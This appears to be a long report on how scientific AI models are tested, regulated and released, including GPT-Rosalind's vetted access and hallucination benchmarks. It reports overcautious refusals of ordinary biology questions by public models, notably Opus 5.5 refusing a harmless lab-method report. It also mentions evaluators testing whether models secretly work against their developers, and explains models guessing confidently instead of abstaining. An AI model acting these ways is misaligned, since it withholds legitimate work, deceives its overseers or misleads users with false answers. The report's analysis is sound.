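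Apollo's terms with OpenAI show what this access can achieve. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information, but it can't remove a finding for being unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

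Such evaluators could tell each lab whether the other is testing for the full six months, which a lab needs to know if its own promise depends on the other's testing. They could also embarrass a lab that cuts its tests short, though this would change the lab's decision only if it lowered the lab's payoff by more than 12. Nothing in the reported terms lets an assessor delay a release, and several models could be released and replaced in four months. The arrangement is therefore better suited to judging how a company works than to stopping a particular launch.

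The assessors aren't looking for factual errors either, so they would pay little attention to a model that gives the wrong boiling point without any attempt to deceive. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will study alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest training run of one type. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

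### Laws and government access

A law could require both labs to test for six months. Each would then earn 48, and neither would have to trust the other, as it would with a promise. If the law covered only one lab, that lab would earn 28 and its rival 60. Askell and colleagues worried about this because AI companies can relocate fairly easily and countries may compete to attract them.

A fine would also work if it added more than 12 to the expected cost of a short test. A regulator that catches half of all offenders would therefore need to charge more than 24.

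The rules in force are milder than this. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes California's SB 53 as the first American law to regulate developers of the most advanced models. According to Anthropic, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice all require these companies to create and publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. A published framework makes a company's conduct easier to check, but the company still decides how long the test lasts. Anthropic meets these requirements with a separate document, so they did not stop it from loosening its voluntary policy.

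The European code, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closest to a rule about testing time. Its period for most tests is 20 business days, or about a month, so it would make the example's short test the legal standard without requiring the long one. A month would still be more time than many testers have had.

In June 2026, an American executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the government has acted as if one existed. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could restore them on 1 July. OpenAI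 initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

A 30-day delay for every lab would leave the order of releases unchanged and give each lab time for its own tests, but a lab that waited alone would be at a disadvantage. With a voluntary framework and case-by-case intervention, a company can't be sure its rivals will face the same delay, and Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of sales under this arrangement. Outsiders also can't tell exactly what the government checks, because in November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. The use of export controls suggests a focus on national security, and the Commerce Department seems unlikely to delay a model because of errors in its citations.

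Lawsuits discourage haste by penalizing developers after the event. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in. In L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta blames a company culture that puts growth and rapid model development ahead of safety. The state wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up the profits from its allegedly risky practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major lab had identified.

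In the example, taking away profits would remove the reason to rush. If a court took the 20 in extra sales that a lab made by releasing early, the lab would earn 40 instead of the 48 it could have earned by waiting. But the court would have to work out how much of a company's income came from releasing early. California's case also concerns how OpenAI ran a dangerous test, not how briefly it tested a product, and the state's claims are so far only allegations.

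### Pacts between rivals and antitrust law

The two labs could agree to test for six months. Each would still gain 12 by breaking the agreement, so they would need a way to check on each other and a penalty for cheating. They would also need legal advice, because competitors who agree on when to sell their products may be breaking antitrust law.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety with each other. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

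The subscribers have a point, at least in principle. If both labs wait, their customers get a more reliable model five months later, and some would rather have the worse one immediately. Antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from making that choice for their customers. Askell and colleagues distinguished between kinds of competition by who gets hurt. A price war is bad for companies and good for buyers, so the law should protect it, but a race to skimp on safety can leave both worse off. They also pointed out that companies can cooperate on safety while competing on everything else. On these grounds, a shared accuracy standard would be easier to defend than a shared release date.

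Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for joint testing methods, but it would probably not reassure a company that wanted to sign a promise to delay a release.

Eleven days after the subscribers sued, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding.

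The accord brings together most of the companies that would have to slow down at the same time, and outside auditors could eventually provide the checking that a pact needs. But none of its four layers sets a minimum testing time, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method. If each company chooses its own auditor and test, a rival can't easily tell whether an audit was thorough. The accord's list of risks includes cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems, but not inaccuracy.

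### Why wrong answers fall outside the rules

Companies and governments wrote these rules with disasters in mind. Some of the tests behind them even count inaccuracy in a model's favour, as OpenAI's worries about misuse of GPT-2 did. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that its models' "own limitations" had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracks.

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria, and ordinary scientific errors fail several of them. The harm must be severe, as defined above. It must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it with the tools of 2021, but people were publishing false results long before then. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, but a journal can usually correct a wrong number. These criteria are sensible for a policy on catastrophes, but errors that are each too small to qualify could still do a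 great deal of damage over millions of questions.

Outside testing can cover accuracy when companies want it to. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results, and OpenAI included tests for hallucination. Each company had an obvious interest in finding the other's mistakes. They tested only models that were already public, so no release had to wait for the results. Companies could run such tests in the weeks before a launch, but they would then have to show unreleased models to their closest competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this could make the race more dangerous, because each company would learn exactly how far ahead or behind it was. A neutral tester who reported only the error rates would avoid most of this problem.

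Consumer law already covers some false statements. At least eight states sued OpenAI before California did, and their claims include that ChatGPT deceived adults with dangerous medical advice. If they win, a wrong answer about a drug could cost a developer far more than a cancelled subscription, and for medical questions the 10 in the example might rise above 22. A chemist who wastes a month on a reaction that a model made up would find it harder to win in court, since no one was injured and the developer can cite its warning that the model makes mistakes.

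## Who may use today's scientific models, and on what grounds?

No law or industry agreement sets terms for releasing a model that gets science wrong, so each developer decides who may use its model. Meta let everyone use Galactica. Most companies that have built well-known scientific models since then have been more selective, though not always for the same reason. Google withheld Med-PaLM, a medical model, because its answers could hurt patients if used without supervision. OpenAI restricts GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, because good answers could help someone make a weapon.

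### Releases since Galactica

The table lists the release terms for six models. AlphaFold 3 predicts molecular structures and is not a language model, but its developer faced the same decision about release terms.

| Model | Who could use it | Main checks | Reason given for the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med-PaLM (Google, December 2022) | Nobody outside Google at first; selected cloud customers could test its successor from April 2023 | Medical exam questions; clinicians' ratings of written answers | Unmonitored use in medicine would be unsafe |
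| AlphaFold 3 (Google DeepMind, May 2024) | Anyone, for non-commercial work on a web server; academics could request the weights from November 2024 | Comparison with known structures; talks with more than 50 experts, partly about biosecurity | Wide use by scientists without undercutting a sister company's drug research |
| OpenScholar (Ai2 and the University of Washington, November 2024) | Everyone, as a download or a public demo | Accuracy of answers and citations | Others should be able to check it and build on it |
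| AI co-scientist (Google, February 2025) | Research organisations that Google accepted as "trusted testers" | Experts' ratings, some laboratory experiments, 1,200 deliberately harmful requests | Learning its strengths and limits first |
| Evo 2 (Arc Institute, February 2025) | Everyone, as a download | Prediction tests; a check that it did badly on the viruses left out of its training | Open research with less risk of misuse |
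| GPT-Rosalind (OpenAI, April 2026) | Approved US companies, later approved organisations worldwide | Research benchmarks and, for later versions, published misuse tests | Preventing biological misuse |

Google announced Med-PaLM less than six weeks after Meta took down the Galactica demo. Clinicians judged that 92.6 per cent of its long answers agreed with the scientific consensus, almost the same share as for other clinicians' answers. They also found incorrect or inappropriate content in 18.7 per cent of its answers, compared with 1.4 per cent of the clinicians'. Google's researchers later wrote in *Nature* that they were withholding the code and weights because of the safety implications of unmonitored use in medical settings. Med-PaLM is the only model in the table whose developer restricted it largely because of the harm its mistakes could cause.

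DeepMind had a commercial reason to restrict AlphaFold 3. When it published the model in *Nature* without the code, hundreds of scientists complained in an open letter that they could not check the results. DeepMind promised to release the code within six months and did so, but academics still had to apply for the weights, and companies could not have them. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science research, said the company had to balance scientists' access against the drug business of its sister company, Isomorphic Labs.

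AlphaFold 3 can also produce false output, such as a neat structure for a stretch of protein that has no fixed shape. But it gives each part of a prediction a confidence score, which is usually low for such stretches, so biologists get a warning that Galactica's users did not get.

The AI co-scientist is a group of Gemini models that propose, criticise and rank research hypotheses. Google had experts rate its proposals, and laboratories tested a few of them, including possible drugs for a form of leukaemia. Hypotheses are expected to be uncertain, so a wrong one does less harm than a wrong drug dose. Google still limited the system to testers, who could tell the company whether the ideas were any good.

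Evo 2 is a language model for DNA. The Arc Institute, a non-profit in California, chose to limit Evo 2's training data instead of restricting who could use the model. Its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code but left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus. But anyone who downloads the weights can train them further, and in 2025 other researchers reported that this restored some of the model's missing ability with these viruses.

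OpenScholar's developers focused on errors. Their model searches 45 million papers and writes its answer from the passages it finds, an approach Taylor and colleagues had put off for Galactica. The developers tested whether the citations supported the answers, then released everything. They had less reason than the Arc Institute to worry about misuse, presumably because a summary of published papers adds little to what a patient reader could find.

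### How access to GPT-Rosalind widened

OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026 as a model for biology, drug discovery and early-stage medical research. At first, only qualified enterprise customers in the United States could use it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) requires customers to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have rules and oversight to prevent misuse, and limit the model to approved users in a secure environment. OpenAI said it wanted to give the model to the scientists best placed to improve human health while keeping strong safeguards against biological misuse.

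The tests published at GPT-Rosalind's launch all measured usefulness, and its gains over OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.4, were mostly modest. GPT-Rosalind solved 75.1 per cent of the biological data-analysis tasks in BixBench and GPT-5.4 solved 73.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. On another benchmark, GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks.

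In a more impressive test, the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished RNA sequences, which could not have been in the model's training data. The model made ten submissions predicting what the sequences do, and the best ranked above the 95th percentile of 57 earlier scores by human experts. But a scientist who gets ten different predictions does not know which is best until somebody runs the experiment.

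On 29 May, OpenAI then opened the model to more groups through a biodefence programme (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). Developers from any country who are building tools such as outbreak models and early-warning systems can apply for access at OpenAI's expense. Selected US government bodies and allied partners with public health or biodefence missions could also apply. Early partners included Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works on vaccines. OpenAI argued that advanced AI should give an advantage to the people who prevent and respond to biological threats.

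Five days later, OpenAI released an updated version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, and let eligible organisations anywhere in the world apply. OpenAI also offers a workspace to organisations without an enterprise account, according to *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*. On 11 September the company ended the "research preview", its name for the trial period, and announced that it would start charging in October.

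OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the two levels of approval in place by November. "Discovery" covers everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, using the 5.5 model with extra safeguards and stricter monitoring. "Research" includes the newest model, GPT-Rosalind-6, and requires a separate review. Laboratories at American universities can apply through an academic plan, while other laboratories need an enterprise or business agreement. Approval for one department does not cover the rest of its university. A scientist who works alone seems unable to get access, except perhaps by building something for the biodefence programme.

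### What OpenAI tested

According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company trained the June version not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and relies on vetted access as the main safeguard. The model should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help somebody make a biological weapon. But it runs without the automatic monitors that OpenAI uses in its public models to block unsafe answers as they are generated. Instead, OpenAI looks for misuse afterwards and can withdraw access. Customers must also guard against misuse by their own staff, which partly answers Solaiman's point that approved users can pass on their passwords.

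GPT-Rosalind-6, released on 30 October, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). Earlier scientific models had scientific training, but OpenAI added no training data for this one and did no further tuning. It changed only which questions the model answers and who may ask them, presumably through the instructions and filters around it.

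OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) separates "beneficial capability" tests, which are about usefulness, from "preparedness" tests, which are about severe harm. There are three usefulness tests. Infobae gives the results, which OpenAI obtained with the largest reasoning budget it tried:

| Usefulness test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | 28.9% | 49.6% |
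| Analysis of genomic data, one attempt | 16.7% | 37.7% |
| Tasks supplied by working scientists | 44.0% | 61.3% |

These are large gains in under five months, but the new model still failed half the chemistry questions and more than three-fifths of the genomics tasks. A failure might be an unfinished analysis, an admission that the data don't settle the question, or a precise but false result. The difference matters to a biologist deciding whether to trust the output, but a single success rate doesn't show it.

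The preparedness part includes eight biological and chemical tests, some of which measure skills that any laboratory would want. In one test, which OpenAI also used in June, scientists wrote out 52 procedures from their own work, introduced mistakes, and asked the model why the experiment had failed. In June, OpenAI listed another troubleshooting test as a measure of usefulness. The two tests measure much the same ability, but OpenAI treats a wrong answer in the first part of the card as a sign that the product needs work, and a wrong answer in the second as reassuring.

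For one of the June misuse tests, OpenAI set the level of concern at 50 per cent correct, because biological experiments have many steps and errors compound. Errors compound equally for honest researchers. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time at each of ten independent steps gets all ten right only about 35 per cent of the time.

One misuse test gives a rough idea of how often the model is wrong. OpenAI and the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote its multiple-choice questions, which cover knowledge relevant to biological threats. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 per cent of them and Astra refused 29.2 per cent. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had refused 1.8 per cent, probably because OpenAI had specially trained it not to refuse. To estimate what the model could do without its safety training, OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. That score was 85.0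 per cent, above the 80 per cent that OpenAI treats as a sign of high capability. Since refusals count as correct, the other 15 per cent must be mostly wrong answers. But the questions are deliberately obscure and the multiple-choice format encourages guessing, so the figure is a poor guide to how often the model is wrong on ordinary research questions.

The October card's contents list no test of hallucination, and the June card has none either. According to heise's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*, OpenAI said at the launch in April that it had tuned the model for scepticism to reduce hallucination and overconfidence, and it told researchers to treat results as preliminary and check them independently. But it did not publish a measurement of whether the tuning had worked.

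OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does better, with a section on hallucinations that includes results for cases users had flagged. The Next Web (2026) reported that the hallucination rate in these cases fell from 12.2 to 4.2 per cent. Some of that improvement should carry over to GPT-Rosalind-6, because the two models have the same weights. However, users can only flag mistakes they notice. GPT-Rosalind-6 also answers many advanced biology questions that Astra refuses, so a test of Astra can't show how often its answers to those questions are false.

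### Is staged release returning?

OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind first to American companies, then to government partners and, about seven weeks after the first step, to organisations worldwide. This fits the definition of staged release. Unlike GPT-2, which users could download, GPT-Rosalind stays on OpenAI's servers, so the company can watch how customers use it and reverse a release decision.

OpenAI published what it and its partners had learned from GPT-2's staged release, including evidence that the model could produce propaganda. It says it will refine GPT-Rosalind's safeguards as it learns from early users, but its June and September announcements of wider access contain no such findings. They mention better benchmark scores, new customers and prices. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI found no misuse in the first seven weeks, found some and handled it, or simply widened access on a convenient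 date.

GPT-2's staged release ended with the full model available to anyone. OpenAI has not described a stage at which the public will get GPT-Rosalind. Its stages differ in how many organisations are approved, and vetting could continue indefinitely.

Anthropic and OpenAI each released a cybersecurity model to a limited group of users in the same month. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to selected organisations, including companies whose software much of the world relies on, so that they could find and repair security holes before others had similar tools. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches AI model GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* reports that on 14 April OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model tuned for defensive security work. OpenAI offered it to vetted security professionals and announced GPT-Rosalind two days later.

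All three restrictions were meant to give defenders a head start, which is worth more in software than in biology. A company can repair a program within days and send the repair to every user. The model that found the flaw is then less dangerous, at least with respect to that flaw, and the model's developer has a reason to move to the next stage. In biology, a vaccine may take months or years, and some of the knowledge involved stays dangerous. This may explain why the limits on biological models look more permanent, although OpenAI has not said so.

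By September OpenAI was using the same arrangement for both subjects. The Next Web reported that the public version of Astra refused to write working attacks on software, and that vetted security teams would get a version that refused fewer legitimate requests.

### Has misuse replaced error as the reason?

For the most prominent biological models, the reason for restricting access has largely shifted from errors to capability. Google held Med-PaLM back when it still made errors a doctor would not, while OpenAI restricts GPT-Rosalind because of what it can do. But the companies had different users in mind. A patient may act on a wrong answer the same day, whereas a drug company tests a compound for years before anyone takes it, so OpenAI can reasonably worry less about mistakes than Google did.

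OpenAI's terms still address the risk of errors. According to Infobae, customers must have a qualified person review the outputs of GPT-Rosalind-6 before using them in experiments, publications or important decisions. A contract with an organisation that can lose its access is a much stronger safeguard than the four disclaimers Galactica's users saw on a web page. Reviewers at Moderna or Amgen, two of OpenAI's early customers, are also better placed to notice a false result than a member of the public.

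A requirement to review the model's output leaves the customer to find its errors. OpenAI checks an applicant's mission, governance and security before granting access, but its published conditions don't include a minimum accuracy for the model.

Vetting users for misuse may still reduce the harm from errors as a side effect, because it keeps out the people least able to check an answer. This doesn't help with the general models, because anyone can use OpenAI's free research plugin, which connects them to more than 50 scientific databases and tools. In June, when OpenAI still gave GPT-Rosalind extra training in biology, Joy Jiao, OpenAI's life sciences research lead, told Buntz (*OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks*, 2026) that the model would bring deeper knowledge of the field to the same plugins. GPT-Rosalind-6 has no such extra training, so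 Astra's public users get a model that has the same underlying knowledge as GPT-Rosalind-6 but refuses more questions. No contract requires these users to have its answers reviewed.

### Private companies as gatekeepers

Vetted access gives a few companies a say in who does advanced biology. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all vet users for their most advanced capabilities. A university ethics committee also decides what scientists may do, but it answers to the university and usually has to follow national rules. OpenAI tells applicants with questions about a decision to follow the instructions in their notice, and it mentions no appeal to anyone outside the company. Its academic plan is limited to American universities, so a poor laboratory in Nairobi will find it harder to get access than a poor one in Ohio.

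Anthropic's experience shows how hard these judgments are. In September it reported five cases of scientists who had used Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons. One wanted help with a grant proposal for research on a modified virus, which can be legitimate. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, Anthropic did not know whether the researchers meant harm. Anthropic closed the accounts because the users had got around its geographic limits and disguised the purpose of sensitive work.

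Concealment is a sensible ground for suspicion, and probably a better one than the research topic alone, but it isn't proof. A virologist in a country that Anthropic does not serve has to hide their location to use Claude, whatever the research is for.

The physician Céline Gounder objected instead that Anthropic acted voluntarily and that no legal guardrails would have made it do so (Gounder 2026, in *Anthropic report*). A public rule about who qualifies for access and who hears complaints could win support both from people who think the companies have too much power and from people who think they do too little. The government access to new models that Washington arranged in 2026 does not provide such a rule, since it concerns whether a model is released, not which laboratories get it.

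The companies reply that somebody has to choose who may use the models, because the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity at Google DeepMind, told The Irish Times that the information used to create a bioweapon is also used to create an antidote or a vaccine. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) makes a similar argument. If a company can't separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge, it has to choose which people get access or refuse everyone. OpenAI can also point out that it has widened access several times and offers free use of the model for biodefence projects.

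### Legitimate questions and refusals

Scientists without vetted access use the public models, which refuse more. Astra's refusal of 29.2 per cent of the Gryphon Scientific questions is deliberate, because those questions are about threats. Most complaints are about refusals in ordinary biology. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist wrote that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the filters blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The post is angry and its author can't be identified, so it is weak evidence of how often this happened.

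However, the researcher Bede Constantinides had similar trouble with Anthropic's Claude Opus. He wrote that it had refused test questions about the structure of DNA and about k-mers (short genetic sequences of a fixed length), but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses in the same week. A filter this inconsistent annoys students and does not reliably stop misuse.

Anthropic replied in the notice that Constantinides received from Opus 5.5, explaining that the model has stronger safeguards because it is more capable, and that these safeguards sometimes flag work close to biology research. OpenAI says Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessor and handles unsafe ones better.

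The companies have also faced the opposite complaint. In April, biosecurity experts who test chatbots said several public ones had given them detailed and dangerous advice. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded that the outputs reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). They also acknowledged continuing risks and said they were strengthening their safeguards. But if public information is harmless in a chatbot, a company needs another reason to refuse a student who asks for it. A better reason is that a strong model, unlike a library, can combine scattered facts and correct a user's mistakes.

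Some scientists told the same reporters that tighter limits could slow medical research. Brian Hie of Stanford, who had used the first Evo model to design a virus that attacks harmful bacteria, said newer versions could help fight cancer but could also be used to create new toxins.

### What open-weight models do to the gate

A refusal prevents harm only if the person can't get the answer elsewhere. Constantinides and a colleague, the molecular biologist Joshua Quick, tested this in September with a single question, at a total cost of $4.59, and published the results as bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026). Quick wrote a request for a report on a laboratory method that removes human DNA from patient samples to make microbial DNA easier to read. They gave it to Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and four open-weight models, all with tools for searching and reading papers.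 Quick then graded the reports.

Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. The other models all answered, and Quick found their factual accuracy high throughout. Two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, got the best grade, 85 per cent, when set to maximum effort, while Opus 5 got 75 per cent.

This is an anecdote, as the two biologists more or less acknowledge by calling it a single example. One person wrote the question and graded the answers, apparently knowing which model had written each, and nobody repeated the test. The comparison also favours the open models a little, because Opus 5 ran at high effort rather than maximum. Kimi K3 tied with Opus 5 at that setting, and the other three open models scored lower. But however the answers are graded, Opus 5.5 refused the task and four freely available models completed it. A researcher whom Opus 5.5 turned away could have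 had a good report from DeepSeek in under four minutes for five cents.

Vetted access can still be useful for the most advanced abilities, for as long as no open model has them. The open models' answers to Quick's harmless question show that the refusal was a mistake, but not that these models would help with a weapon as well as GPT-Rosalind-6 could. Experts told SFist's source, *The New York Times*, that an attack would still take considerable expertise beyond a chatbot's instructions.

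That period may be short. Within about six months of AlphaFold 3's announcement, two other groups had released similar models, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. Boltz-1's licence allowed commercial use, so drug companies that could not get DeepMind's weights had an alternative. These rivals made DeepMind's restrictions matter less, but there is no sign that they prompted its own release, which it had promised before either model appeared.

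Open models also affect whether mistakes are caught. Some reports in the September comparison repeated a claim that the method can't detect a certain class of viruses, and cited a study that had not tested for them. Quick knew the subject well enough to notice. A laboratory with access to GPT-Rosalind has agreed to have somebody qualified check for such mistakes, but a laboratory that has given up on models that refuse its requests and downloaded an open one has made no such agreement.

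## How often do these models make confident scientific errors, and can tests find them before release?

A scientific model can state a false fact, cite a paper that doesn't exist, overstate a study's findings in a summary, or get a data analysis wrong. Researchers measure these errors separately, so there is no single error rate. The measurements of false facts are the most recent. The best studies of citations and summaries tested models that developers have since replaced. For data analysis, the main published scores measure how often a model succeeds, but not how often it presents a failed analysis as a successful one.

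### False facts and the "hallucination rate"

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, regularly measures the models' factual knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of its test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including science, engineering, mathematics and health. An AI system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and discarded those that were ambiguous or too easy. The model being tested can't search for anything and is told to answer only if it is confident.

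Another model then marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coke made from coal, in millions of British thermal units per ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. An answer that admits uncertainty counts as not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, then

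$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+p+i+a},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate therefore covers only the questions that the model fails to answer correctly. A rate of 59 per cent means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59 per cent of those questions when it could have abstained, not that 59 per cent of all its answers are false.

Artificial Analysis published the rates below in October and November 2026, based on a revised set of 3,000 questions. The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

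| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |

A model with a higher rate can still make fewer errors if it answers more questions correctly. Suppose two models each face 1,000 questions. The first answers 900 correctly and 60 of the other 100 wrongly, a rate of 60 per cent. The second answers 500 correctly and 100 of the other 500 wrongly, so its rate is only 20 per cent, but it makes 40 more errors.

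In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the ranking reported in The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, Gemini gave false answers to 88 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5. But Gemini answered 53 per cent of all questions correctly and GPT-5 only 39 per cent, so Gemini gave false answers to about 41 per cent of all questions and GPT-5 to about 49 per cent.

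GPT-6.2 Astra also had the second-highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), behind Claude Fable 5.2. For two of the other models, the number of false answers can be worked out from the company's net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. With accuracy *A* and hallucination rate *h*, both as fractions, the net score is 100 × (*A* − *h*(1 − *A*)). Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Gemini 4 Carbon a net score of 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 48. Carbon must therefore have answered about 59 per cent of the questions correctly and 5 per cent falsely, and Opus about 65 and 17 per cent. Opus answered more questions correctly, but about one in five of its definite answers was false, compared with one in fourteen of Carbon's.

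Gemini 4 Argon had a net score of at most 46, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly. Its very low rate means it usually abstained when it didn't know the answer, and it often didn't know.

The questions are hard and the models had to answer from memory, so the figures overstate how often they are wrong in everyday use. The figures may be closer to the error rate a specialist would see when asking about obscure details without a search tool. The models have also improved quickly. At the test's launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one, and the best net score was 4.8. Within a year, Carbon scored 54 on a version of the test from which the company had removed the questions that had become too easy.

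### Why models guess instead of abstaining

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and two colleagues (2025) trace guessing to the way developers train and score models. Three of the four worked at OpenAI. They show mathematically that a base model will make errors even if its training text contains none. It learns spelling easily because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Much scientific data has the same problem, since a measurement may appear in only one paper.

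References don't fit this explanation so well. Researchers publicise their papers, so most titles appear many times online, yet models have often invented references. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a neural network may store a list of titles less well than a database does.

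Further training could teach a model to abstain, but developers choose between versions partly by their benchmark scores. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. On most, a correct answer earned one point and anything else earned nothing, so even a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right had a higher expected score than abstaining.

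A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *L* points and "I don't know" earns 0, then a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of

$$p-L(1-p)$$

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). Without a penalty, the model should always guess. It should guess only if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right when the penalty is 1 point, 75 per cent when it is 3 points, and 90 per cent when it is 9 points. The table gives the expected score of a guess. Its first row has the same odds as the best guess in the earlier melting-point example.

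| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.15 | −0.70 | −2.40 | −7.50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues also showed how accuracy scores discourage a simple safeguard. They gave four models 4,326 short factual questions. In one condition, each model answered once. In the other, it answered twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The shares of false answers below are calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty.

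| Model | Correct, single answer | Correct, with the check | False, single answer | False, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the false answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. But it also removed some correct answers from every model, so a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would place each one lower with the check than without it.

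Kalai and colleagues propose adding the penalty for a wrong answer to the questions in existing benchmarks, so that a model can guess in an exam and abstain elsewhere. This would improve the incentives, but today's models don't respond well enough to such instructions. When the questions stated penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. AA-Omniscience also instructs models to abstain when unsure, and many guess anyway.

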